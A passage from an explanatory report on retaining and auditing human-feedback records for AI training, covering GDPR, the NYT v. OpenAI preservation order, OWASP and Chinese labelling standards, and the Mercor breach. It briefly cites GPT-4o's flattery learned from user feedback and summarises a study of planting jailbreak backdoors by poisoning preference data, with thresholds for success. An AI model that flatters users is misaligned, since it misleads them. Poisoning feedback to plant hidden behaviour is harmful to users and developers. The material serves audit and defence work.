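Purpose limitation matters just as much. A company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. A possible future audit is a weak reason to keep a stranger's medical question for five years, particularly if the company never mentioned audits when it collected the question. The company has a better case if it named the purpose from the start, as Anthropic does in its policy on personal data in training material, which covers feedback along with web pages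 and purchased data. How long Anthropic keeps the material depends partly on how long the models trained on it stay in service, and on how long the company needs it to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". The second factor is close to a definition of a retrospective audit. The policy gives no period, though, and it isn't obvious how it fits with the five-year limit for ratings.

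OpenAI and Google keep feedback for broader purposes, such as safety, research and fixing faults, and an audit could plausibly come under any of these. The GDPR also lets a company keep data longer for scientific research, statistics or archiving in the public interest if it adds safeguards. It is debatable whether a company's private inquiry into its own chatbot counts as scientific research, so relying on this would be risky.

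OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" to train on feedback, a legal ground under the GDPR for using personal data without asking for consent. Google relies on the same ground to improve its models. If a user objects, the company must stop using their data this way unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's interests.

Users also have a right to erasure, for example when a company no longer needs the data, when a user withdraws the consent the company relied on, or when a user's objection succeeds. A company may refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if erasure would seriously impair research or make it impossible. Other exceptions protect free expression and public health. None is specifically for audits, so a company that wants to keep a record for an auditor has to justify keeping it under one of these exceptions.

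These rules apply only to personal data, so de-linking is important. If data is anonymous, meaning nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, the GDPR doesn't apply and the company may keep the data indefinitely. Pseudonymised data is still personal data. Removing an email address from a rated conversation doesn't make the conversation anonymous if the user wrote "my landlord, Declan Byrne, won't fix the boiler at 14 Mount Street". That message would identify both the user and the landlord, who never used the chatbot or agreed to anything.

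A company can also separate data from a user's identity but keep the means to reconnect them. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, the company separated flagged conversations from the user's ID before training its safety systems on them, but reserved the right to re-identify them to act against the user. That rule applied to flagged content, not ratings. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it. This promise is useful, but it suggests that re-identification may be possible.

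De-linking also makes feedback harder to audit. If 500 thumbs-up clicks praise the same flattering style, an auditor can't tell whether they came from 500 people or one very keen user unless the records include some kind of code for each user. Keeping that code would make the records more useful, but they would still be subject to the GDPR.

### A deletion request after training

Suppose the tenant in the earlier invented case lives in Dublin. On 10 September the tenant deletes the conversation about withholding rent and asks the company to erase everything connected with it. The company has already used the question in a preference comparison and trained model 5.3 partly on that comparison. The model has been in use since June.

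The copy in the tenant's account is easy to find, and the company deletes it within 30 days. The copy attached to the thumbs-down is harder to find because it no longer has a user ID. Under the GDPR, the right to erasure doesn't apply if a company can show that it can't tell which data belongs to the person asking, unless that person supplies information that identifies it. Anthropic says that it doesn't link personal data in its training material to individuals, which limits its ability to find the data on request, and that it may decline a request if it has a lawful reason. The tenant quotes a sentence about the boiler, and a text search finds both the rated conversation and the comparison made from it. No pending lawsuit or legal duty requires the company to keep them, so it deletes the text.

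The company's own model wrote answers A and B, but they may repeat the landlord's name or the address. To be safe, the company deletes them too and keeps only the fields that don't identify anyone.

| What remains | What an auditor can still learn |
|---|---|
| Topic (housing), month (March), thumbs-down | Somebody was unhappy with an answer about housing before the model changed |
| A long, B short; 5 out of 8 for B | The annotator slightly preferred the shorter answer |
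| Annotator 0417, version 7 of the instructions | The annotator was working under rules that called for direct answers |
| Kept, counted twice; RM-12, R-88, version 5.3 | The judgment reached the model that people are complaining about |
| Erased in September | The text is missing because of a request, not because of poor record-keeping |

The auditor can no longer see that A warned about eviction and B did not, which was the reason for looking at the pair. The company could have prevented this by storing the answer to a simple question, such as "does this response include a legal warning?", when it made the label. The record would then still contain "A yes, B no", which identifies nobody. Lyu and Rahmani's system already stores such answers, for a different reason.

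The remaining data might still be personal. A record that combines a rare topic, an exact time and a small town might identify someone, whereas a complaint about housing in March could be anyone's. If a separate table links record numbers to accounts, the company has to destroy that link as well. OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request to prove it complied. An auditor of the model might want to use these records to explain gaps in the data, but they relate to named people and exist for another purpose, so an anonymous note in the training record would be better.

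Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained or training runs in progress. In the invented case, version 5.3 still leaves out the eviction warning, but one piece of the evidence for why it does so is gone.

One deletion out of 400,000 hardly matters, but people don't delete at random. They are probably more likely to erase a conversation about eviction than one about paint colours. Suppose the company has 4,000 comparisons about housing, of which 1,000 concern eviction. Annotators preferred the shorter answer in 80% of the eviction comparisons and 55% of the rest, or 61% overall. If users then erase half of the eviction conversations, the overall figure falls to 59%, and the auditor still has 500 eviction comparisons to read. So even heavy deletion concentrated on one topic would leave enough records to explain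 a broad fault like this one, but it could leave too few to explain a fault that came from a few dozen conversations.

The end of a retention period harms an audit more than users' deletion requests do, because the company then deletes everything from a given date at once, including ordinary conversations that nobody asked it to erase.

### Retention periods and the life of a model

OpenAI's flattery and goblin faults came to light within days or months, so a three-year retention limit would not have hindered either inquiry, provided the company had kept the records.

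Slower faults would be more difficult. The period starts when a user gives the feedback, not when the company releases the model, so the time left after release is

retention period − age of the feedback at release.

Under a three-year limit, feedback that is a year old when a model is released remains available to auditors for two more years. Some models stay in use for longer. In September 2026, OpenAI's list of models eligible for free use in return for shared data still included the version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, which was then 28 months old. The list is a rough guide to what is in service, since it also included GPT-4.5, with a note that OpenAI had shut it down in July 2025. Under a three-year limit, any feedback from before September 2023 would have been deleted while that version of GPT-4o was apparently still available. A five-year limit would have preserved it until 2028.

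Later models extend the time further. Anthropic may reuse the same training material for newer models, and developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, which is how OpenAI thinks the goblins spread. For example, a company might receive a batch of feedback in January 2026, release a model trained on it that July, and then release a new model every July, each trained partly on the previous model's outputs. Each model might be in use for two years.

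| Model | In use | Feedback still there at the end, with a 3-year limit | With a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 2026 to July 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| B | July 2027 to July 2029 | No | Yes |
| C | July 2028 to July 2030 | No | Yes |
| D | July 2029 to July 2031 | No | No |

On these assumptions, two extra years of storage cover two more generations of models. The same period would cover more generations at companies that release models more often. Google's limit would be long enough to cover most faults in a model trained directly on the feedback, and Anthropic's would also cover a few of the models descended from it.

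An auditor may not often need to go back that far. To fix model D, the company mainly has to find the bad examples in D's own training data, which is recent. OpenAI, for example, could filter out mentions of goblins without knowing which user first liked one. The original feedback helps show how the habit began and whether the same mistake is still affecting other models. To keep that information, a company could delete the conversations after three years but keep the anonymous fields, such as the topic, the judgment, the version of the instructions and the models trained on the record, for as long as any descendant of those models is in use.

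## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

From May to September 2025, a federal court in New York required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. These were ordinary chat logs rather than feedback records, and they weren't being kept for safety purposes. But the opposing party in a lawsuit could demand feedback records in the same way. The dispute has also produced some of the few public figures on the effort needed to search and anonymise conversations in bulk.

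The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers later filed their own suits. They claim OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces parts of them for users. The publishers could use chat logs to measure how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

In a US civil case, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. A company that knows, or should know, that its records may matter to a lawsuit must stop routinely deleting them, which lawyers call a legal hold. OpenAI and the publishers disagreed over whether the hold covered chats that users had chosen to delete.

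### Which chats the order covered

OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion covers temporary chats, most API logs and chats that users delete. OpenAI told the Times about this in February 2024 and says it heard no objection for ten months.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep everything. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. The publishers asked again in May, and Wang agreed. Her two-page *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

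The order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and to most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores prompts or answers.

The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete the conversation, so the deleted chats might contain more evidence than the surviving ones. In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) replied that nobody had produced evidence of this, and that it already had tens of billions of chats to sample. It also pointed out that API customers can't choose which logs to delete, so the theory could not apply to them. That seems right. For consumers the theory was plausible but untested, and Wang had the parties compare deleted chats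 with retained ones. The result isn't in the public filings, which is unfortunate because auditors face the same question when users have deleted some of the records.

Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews Wang's decisions, rejected the objection. According to the news report *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings.

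OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case* describes an exception for accounts and domains that the Times flags. In October 2025 OpenAI still held some chats from April to September, but it no longer had to keep any from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

That store presumably starts in April because chats deleted in the second half of that month were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. If so, it probably includes deleted conversations with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was in use in late April. An auditor could learn from them, but OpenAI has said it can use the data only to meet its legal obligations.

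### The sample of 20 million chats

Both sides proposed reading only a sample of the tens of billions of conversations. The publishers first suggested 1.4 billion, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before settling for 20 million. The sample came from chats OpenAI had kept normally, not from the deleted ones it was holding under the order.

OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the matches, while the publishers wanted all of it. In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats involve their content, or 200 to 1,200 chats out of 20 million. It proposed to find these chats with search terms and by matching runs of words from the articles, and to label the rest automatically by what people were using ChatGPT for.

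OpenAI argued that removing names, contact details and account numbers doesn't make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It cited AOL, which in 2006 released the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Reporters at the Times itself identified one of them. OpenAI (2025) also noted that the publishers had called producing 82,150 of their own logs too burdensome. News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in joint filings, dismissed the privacy concern as "a pretext".

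Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. She reasoned that even chats with no news content were relevant, because OpenAI's defence of fair use (a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission) relies partly on how people use ChatGPT. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she found that three safeguards protected privacy sufficiently: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use the evidence. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. An appeals court had been stricter about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

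The search OpenAI proposed would probably have found most of the copied text, since the publishers knew which articles to look for. An auditor investigating an unexplained fault often doesn't know what to search for, as Anthropic's auditing game showed, so they would have more reason to want the whole sample.

### The cost of searching and anonymising

OpenAI keeps chats searchable for about 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. Only a few details of a compressed chat, such as its date, remain searchable. OpenAI says it would have to unpack and process every compressed chat to find all the ones that mention The New York Times.

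The public filings contain few figures for this work. OpenAI estimated that full compliance with the preservation order would take "months of engineering time", but the public version omits the number of months and the cost. For the sample, OpenAI's witness Vincent Monaco estimated that removing identifying details would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. That is three or four working days of labour, plus computing costs that the public version also omits. This would still cost far more than storage, since 20 million chats of 10 kilobytes each would cost about $4 a month to store at the prices quoted earlier.

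The work took much longer than estimated. The publishers chose the chats in August 2025, and OpenAI delivered them on 15 December. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

How much of the burden was real is disputed. In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI had anonymised 78 million chats by June 2023 and already had tools to search such collections, while telling the court that it would have to build them. These are an opponent's allegations, not findings, and they rely on Monaco's testimony from April 2026, much of which remains secret. The court also ordered OpenAI to produce the 78 million chats. OpenAI then told the publishers that the chats had been available for inspection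 since April 2025.

OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. This could be worse for an audit than a slow search, because an auditor might have every record and still not know what a field called "status" or "source" meant when someone filled it in.

Both sides have spent heavily on the wider legal dispute. OpenAI says it has put "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" into discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity. Much of that presumably went to lawyers, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a cooperative audit.

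### Penalties for lost evidence

US federal rules let a court penalise a party that loses electronic records it should have preserved. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the court can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable. A company that routinely deletes records before it has any reason to expect a lawsuit doesn't face these penalties.

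In their July motion, News Plaintiffs ask the court to apply these rules to OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats after the Times sued and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million chats in the sample because it had let the originals be deleted, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that the logs show substantial copying, and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

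OpenAI said in June 2025 that it had taken the steps immediately available to comply and was preserving text prompts and outputs from consumer ChatGPT and the API. In August 2026 it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid proving their case. Reports up to mid-September mention no ruling on the motion. Rijo (2026) reported in early November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment, which would settle some or all of the case without a trial.

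### The deleted book datasets

The authors suing OpenAI have the opposite complaint, that it deleted two collections of training data, Books1 and Books2, before they sued. OpenAI stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, according to the timeline in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 and 2 datasets* (2025). The Authors Guild sued in September 2023. The authors' filing, Class Plaintiffs' *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), alleges that the books came from Library Genesis, a pirate site. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

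OpenAI told the authors in 2024 that it had deleted the collections because of "non-use". When they asked for more detail, it said its reasons were privileged, meaning they were part of confidential communications with its lawyers. OpenAI (2025) denies that it changed its position.

In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege by putting its own good faith at issue, as Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains. The messages could show that OpenAI knew it was infringing copyright, which would increase the damages. At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said they might be privileged after all, but that OpenAI's shifting account was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Pascal, a newsletter writer, reports that Stein later restored the privilege but left the facts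 of the deletion open to discovery. In July 2026 the authors were still planning to seek penalties for the deletion.

In a case against Anthropic, another judge, William Alsup, had expected the company to delete pirated books after training, because keeping a permanent library of them could infringe copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025) sums up the two rulings as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't," and a company might conclude that it faces legal risk whether it deletes material or keeps it.

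This seems too pessimistic for feedback records. Both rulings concerned books that the companies had allegedly taken from pirate sites, whereas a developer usually has some right to hold its annotators' labels. OpenAI was also in difficulty partly because it had no explanation for the deletion that it was willing to defend in full. A company can avoid much of this by deleting on a fixed schedule and noting the reason at the time in an ordinary business record, not only in messages to its lawyers.

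### Whether retention duties lead companies to record less

The exemption for customers with zero data retention suggests that companies can easily avoid such orders by not storing data in the first place. A court could make OpenAI keep data it would have deleted, but OpenAI had no stored data from those customers. If any stored record might one day help an opponent in court, companies have a reason to record less, and a duty to keep records for audits could leave auditors with fewer of them.

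The companies' behaviour gives this argument only limited support. When the order ended, OpenAI said it was returning to its usual 30-day deletion policy, not a stricter one. It still keeps most chats because users want their history, and it trains on some of those chats. Anthropic's 30-day logging rule for its most capable models came well after the rulings against OpenAI. Developers also can't train a reward model on preference comparisons without recording them.

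The records most at risk are probably the ones only an auditor would want, such as an annotator's reasons for a choice, a tester's remark that a new model feels slightly off, or a memo about why the reward weights changed. They have little commercial value once the model is released, and some would be very damaging in court. A cautious lawyer might tell testers to raise their doubts by phone. Outsiders couldn't know how often this happens.

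Litigation may also discourage companies from building search tools. OpenAI resisted searching its chats by arguing that it would be slow and expensive, and the publishers now want the court to punish it because, they allege, it had the tools all along. An audit requires a developer to link its feedback records and make them searchable, but doing so would make it harder for the developer to argue that a search is too much work.

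A legal hold applies only to records that exist, so a company can escape it by recording nothing. A law could instead require developers to create particular records, such as the weight of each reward signal in every training run, so that a missing record would itself be a breach. Even under such a law, a nervous employee could leave the comment box empty.

### Ways to limit the exposure

Sampling exposes fewer people's records, but it works much better for common faults than for rare ones. By the publishers' estimate, a random sample of 100,000 chats would include between one and six that contain the publishers' content. Flattery by GPT-4o was probably common enough to appear in a sample of a few thousand.

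Companies can also restrict who sees the records and where. OpenAI allowed only a small, audited legal and security team to see the chats it held under the order. The publishers' experts had to inspect OpenAI's training data on the company's laptops, in a single room in San Francisco. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. Restricting access this way protects the data, but it also lets the company being examined control how fast the examination goes.

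A protective order can limit what opponents do with the records they receive. OpenAI argued, citing the appeals court's ruling on wiretaps, that such an order doesn't prevent the first disclosure, to the opponent's lawyers and experts. A company also can't count on the order's terms when it decides what to record, because a court sets them only once there is a case.

A law could remove that uncertainty by allowing audit records to be used only for audits. A company can't guarantee this itself, as OpenAI's users learned when the court overrode their deletions. But a complete ban on other uses would be unfair to people with genuine claims. If the tenant in the earlier invented case were evicted after following the chatbot's advice, version 7 of the annotators' instructions could be the best evidence against the developer. A narrower law could protect only what people write for an audit, such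 as testers' candid remarks and annotators' explanations, and leave the instructions, labels and reward weights open to discovery.

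## Tying each label to the person who gave it

Developers often buy labels from companies that recruit and pay the annotators and know who they are. When a developer exports the labels for training, the export may omit the annotators' names. An auditor can then see that somebody preferred the shorter answer about withholding rent, but not whether the same person made 500 similar choices. In 2026 the editors of a security standard added a requirement to keep the link between each label and its annotator. This would help auditors, but it also creates risks for the annotators.

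### The OWASP requirement

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a voluntary catalogue of 191 testable requirements. Its Level 1 requirements cover what every AI system should have, even a low-risk internal tool. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

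In *C1.6*, Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, argued that a hostile annotator could steer a model in ways that ordinary checks on training data would miss. Komenda therefore proposed a separate section on human feedback, which lasted three days.

| Proposed on 20 March | Level | Outcome on 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Tie each preference comparison to an authenticated annotator | 2 | Komenda rewrote it to cover identity after export, then moved it into an existing Level 1 requirement |
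| Protect each record (prompt, both answers, annotator, time) with a hash or signature on submission | 2 | Komenda dropped it and added feedback records to an existing Level 2 requirement |
| Look for signs of coordinated manipulation before training a reward model | 3 | Komenda dropped it |

Otto Sulin, another project leader, had objected that the new section overlapped with existing labelling requirements, which already called for access controls, audit logs and hashes. The one gap Sulin identified was that the existing rules covered annotators' identities inside the labelling platform but didn't require that information to be kept when the data was exported. Under requirement 1.3.1, assessors now verify that identity data stays with the dataset, so that every annotation or preference pair can be traced to "a specific, verified human annotator throughout the training pipeline".

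The project merged this wording into version 1.0, which is now the latest stable version. OWASP locks a version only on release, so the editors could have changed the text after March. A company that claims to comply should cite the version it used.

As a side effect, the merger moved identity tracking from Level 2 to Level 1, which makes it a baseline for every AI system, although Komenda had proposed it only for the more sensitive ones. It also dropped the list of fields, which had included the time of each judgment. The requirement for hashes no longer specifies when to apply them, so a developer could add them after somebody had altered the labels. The merger also removed the check for manipulation, the only proposal that would have used the identity data. The stated reason was overlap, but none of the four labelling requirements includes a search for suspicious patterns.

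Requirement 1.3.1, read literally, also doesn't suit much current training data. For example, no human annotator chose between the answers in the preference pairs for *Olmo 3*, so the choices can't be traced to one.

China has a more detailed standard, in force since November 2025, but it is a recommended standard, so companies may choose whether to follow it. *Cybersecurity technology — Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration (SAC), requires labelling organisations to log every correction with both annotators, both versions of the label and both times. When annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides, and the organisation keeps a record of the decision. Unlike OWASP's rule, the standard therefore preserves disputes over a label as well as its author.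 Neither the standard nor OWASP's rule sets a retention period.

### One annotator in a hundred

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to record who gave each label. On 1 April, a developer replaces version 7 of its instructions, which called for direct answers, with version 8, under which annotators should prefer answers that mention legal risks. Ninety-nine annotators switch, but annotator 0362 never opens the email about the change and keeps using version 7.

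Over the following weeks, each of the 100 annotators makes 4,000 comparisons. In 200 of these, one answer includes a legal warning and the other doesn't. Annotators using version 8 choose the answer with the warning 90% of the time, and annotator 0362 chooses it 20% of the time.

| Group | Pairs with one warning | Warning preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 99 on version 8 | 19,800 | 17,820 | 90% |
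| Annotator 0362 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 17,860 | 89.3% |

Nobody would investigate a fall from 90% to 89.3%, but grouping the labels by annotator makes the problem obvious, and would have done so much sooner. An annotator who preferred warnings 90% of the time would choose them in at most two of ten pairs about once in 2.7 million tries.

Recording who gave each label also makes the errors easier to fix. The dataset contains 2,140 votes against warnings, and 160 of them came from 0362. Without annotator codes, the developer could remove those 160 only by removing all 2,140, including 1,980 judgments by people who followed the new instructions and had some reason to prefer the other answer. With codes, someone can recheck 0362's 200 pairs in a day or two and leave the other 3,800 comparisons alone, since the change in the instructions didn't affect them.

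So few labels would probably make little difference to the model if they were spread evenly over many topics. But labelling companies often give specialised work to people who know the subject. If 0362 used to be a housing adviser, all 200 pairs might concern eviction. If the dataset has only 400 such pairs, labellers prefer the answer with the warning in 220 of them, or 55%, and a model trained on these labels learns almost nothing about whether to warn tenants.

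The code identifies whose labels differ, but the auditor needs dates to work out why. Before 1 April, when version 7 of the instructions was in force, everyone chose the answer with the warning about 20% of the time. On 1 April the rate rose to 90% for the other 99 annotators and didn't change for 0362, which suggests that 0362 missed the update rather than being careless or malicious. A field recording the version of the instructions used for each label would settle the question. A developer who kept only the annotator's identity, as OWASP's wording allows, could easily dismiss 0362 for bad work. The Chinese standard requires labelling organisations to retrain and re-examine annotators when the instructions change substantially, so their training records should show that 0362 missed a session.

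Knowing who gave each label helps little when the instructions are wrong. If version 8 had contained a mistake, the 99 people who followed it would all have made the same error, and the only outlier would have been 0362, who would have been right by accident. To find the wrong labels, the auditor has to group them by instruction version instead of by person.

### Disagreement, error and sabotage

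Some annotators who differ from the rest are right. Suppose five of the 100 use wheelchairs and mark down travel advice that doesn't mention step-free access. An outlier filter would remove their labels first, and the model would be trained as if access didn't matter.

Repeated judgments can help separate disagreement from error. If a developer shows people the same pair again a few weeks later, the wheelchair users will mostly make the same choice, while someone who was clicking at random will often choose differently. The developer needs codes to match each person's first answer with the second. The test isn't perfect, since the person coded 0362 would also be consistent. The arbitration records in the Chinese standard would add the arbitrator's decision on disputed labels, although an arbitrator can share the majority's blind spot.

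A careful saboteur is harder to catch, because most of their answers are ordinary. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much corrupted feedback it takes to plant a hidden harmful behaviour. The behaviour survived all of training only when at least about 5% of the comparisons were corrupt. But corrupting just 0.5% was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers in the affected cases from 75% to 44%.

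In the invented example, each annotator supplies 1% of the labels. By these figures, one saboteur could damage the reward model, but planting a behaviour in the finished chatbot would take about five. With 1,000 annotators sharing the work equally, it would take about 50. This is reassuring for large projects but less so for small ones, where a single specialist may supply a tenth of the data. The experiment used one kind of attack on fairly small models, so the 5% is a rough guide and not a safe limit.

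Codes let a developer calculate each person's share of the labels and cap it. They don't help if one person works under five codes, which is presumably why OWASP's wording includes "verified". But to verify annotators, a labelling company has to check something like a passport or a face, and then it has to protect that personal data.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to provide feedback for training AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In late March 2026, an attacker published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor (2026) explained in a public statement that the tampered versions stole login credentials from any system that installed them.

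Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported the company's confirmation of the breach on 2 April. Mercor gave its contractors details later, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June. It told them that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded personal information, and it offered them two years of free credit monitoring.

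It is less clear how many people this affected. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* quotes the company as finding that the breach affected sensitive information for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, with no evidence of fraud. Even 1% of five million would be 50,000 people. A class action reported in The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) covers more than 40,000 people.

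The more alarming descriptions of the stolen data come from a leak site and from people suing Mercor. According to Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*, the site published what it presented as Mercor's Slack data, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking to the company's AI systems. Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *USA*, counted at least seven class actions by 22 April, alleging that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm behind one of the suits, cites reports that the intruders took several terabytes of data. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' allegations, calling them speculative.

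None of these accounts shows that preference labels leaked with names attached. The Next Web warned that the breach might have exposed AI companies' training methods, but Mercor said the effect on customers' data was limited because many customers have annotators work on the customers' own platforms. In those cases, Mercor held the annotators' identities while the customer held the labels, so an intruder at Mercor would have had to break into a second company to learn how a particular person had judged a chatbot's answers. If every labelling company and developer kept full names next to every label, a break-in at any one of them would expose both the names and the labels.

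### What annotators stand to lose

An annotator who has compared 4,000 pairs of answers, some of them about abortion, religion or immigration, has in effect completed a very long opinion survey. The annotator may also have explained a choice by mentioning an illness or a divorce. If this record is stolen, a bank or credit agency can't help limit the damage as it can when a stolen passport scan leads to fraud.

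The danger is greater where the state cares about the answers. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the Chinese standard's 2024 draft by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the draft treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. Under the final standard, the log names both the person who first approved an answer and the person who corrected it. An annotator who let through a forbidden remark about the government would therefore be on record by name. The same log would also help in finding out why a model refuses harmless questions about history.

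Surveillance can also go well beyond what an audit needs. The lawsuits allege that Mercor monitored contractors' activity and used software that captured their screens. To find 0362's mistake, an auditor needs only the annotator's code, the judgment, the date and the version of the instructions. Screenshots might show that 0362 never opened the email, but a record of who confirmed reading it might show the same thing without capturing private information, such as a bank balance in another window.

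Tying labels to individuals could also let a labelling company blame an annotator for its own mistake. A company that has promised customers high-quality labels has a reason to treat an odd pattern as one worker's failure, particularly if it would otherwise have to admit that it sent out the instructions badly. Labelling work often comes with confidentiality terms, which could stop an annotator from showing an outside auditor the instructions that would explain the pattern. A developer could fix this with a clause that lets annotators speak to its auditors, and could also let them see and comment on their own records. Few annotators could insist on such terms themselves, because a company can stop sending them tasks.

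Identity records can also protect annotators, some of whom must read requests for help with suicide or violence so that a model can be taught how to respond. The Chinese standard recommends at least 200 safety examples for each type of risk, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety example, so at least two people see each one. A log of who read what would let a company rotate the worst material among annotators, and would help a worker who later became ill prove what the job had involved. An employer could also misuse the log by refusing work to anyone with heavy exposure. Workers would benefit more from the log if they could obtain their own records.

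### Who should hold the key

In the invented example, the developer needed 0362's name for little of the analysis. A code was enough to show that the same person had made all 200 judgments. Someone still has to keep the key, the table that links codes to people, or nobody could ask 0362 what happened. As long as the key exists, European privacy law applies to the codes.

The simplest arrangement is for the labelling company to keep the key matching annotators' names to their codes, since it needs the names anyway to pay them. Alternatively, the company could give the key to an independent firm and delete its own record of the matches once it has paid the annotators. The firm would release a name only if, say, both the developer and an auditor asked for it. This costs more and adds another company that could be breached, but an intruder there would find names and codes without any judgments.

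Group-level documentation avoids codes. CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a set of questions for people who build annotated datasets. The questions cover how they designed the task, which annotators they chose and why, what platform they used, what they paid, how they handled disagreement, and how they will maintain the dataset. CrowdWorkSheets goes further into the annotators' circumstances than a datasheet does. A developer could publish the answers without naming anyone, but a description of a very small group, such as "two annotators from Malta", might identify its members to their colleagues.

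| Arrangement | Could it find 0362's mistake? | If the labelling company loses the contract | If the labelling company closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer holds codes, labelling company holds the key | Yes | The codes still work, but the company has little reason to look up a name | The codes still work, but the key may vanish or pass to a buyer |
| Developer holds codes, independent firm holds the key | Yes | No change, if the developer keeps paying the firm | No change, if the key was complete and up to date |
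| CrowdWorkSheets only | No, the average is 89.3% | The document survives, but follow-up questions may go unanswered | The document survives, but nobody can check it |

A contract can end abruptly. Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days of the breach and later ended it, according to Teiss. A customer in that position keeps what it has already exported, but getting anything else depends on its contract or the former vendor's goodwill. If it hires a replacement vendor, some of the same annotators may move there and receive new codes. The developer could then count one person as two, for example if annotator 0362 became 2093.

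The Chinese draft standard required labelling organisations, at the end of a task, to dispose of the data as their contract specified or, if the contract didn't cover this, to delete biometric and other sensitive information. The final standard omits this rule. Organisations therefore have more freedom to keep records for an audit, but also to keep a former annotator's face scan without good reason.

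A developer could keep the codes, dates and instruction versions for as long as any model trained on the labels is in use, but have the key destroyed after two or three years, when few annotators would remember why they chose one answer over another. Before the key is destroyed, whoever holds it should check for people with more than one code and merge their records, because nobody can do it afterwards. The developer should write these terms into the contract before the first label arrives, when the labelling company is more likely to agree to them.

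## What EU and US law requires developers to keep

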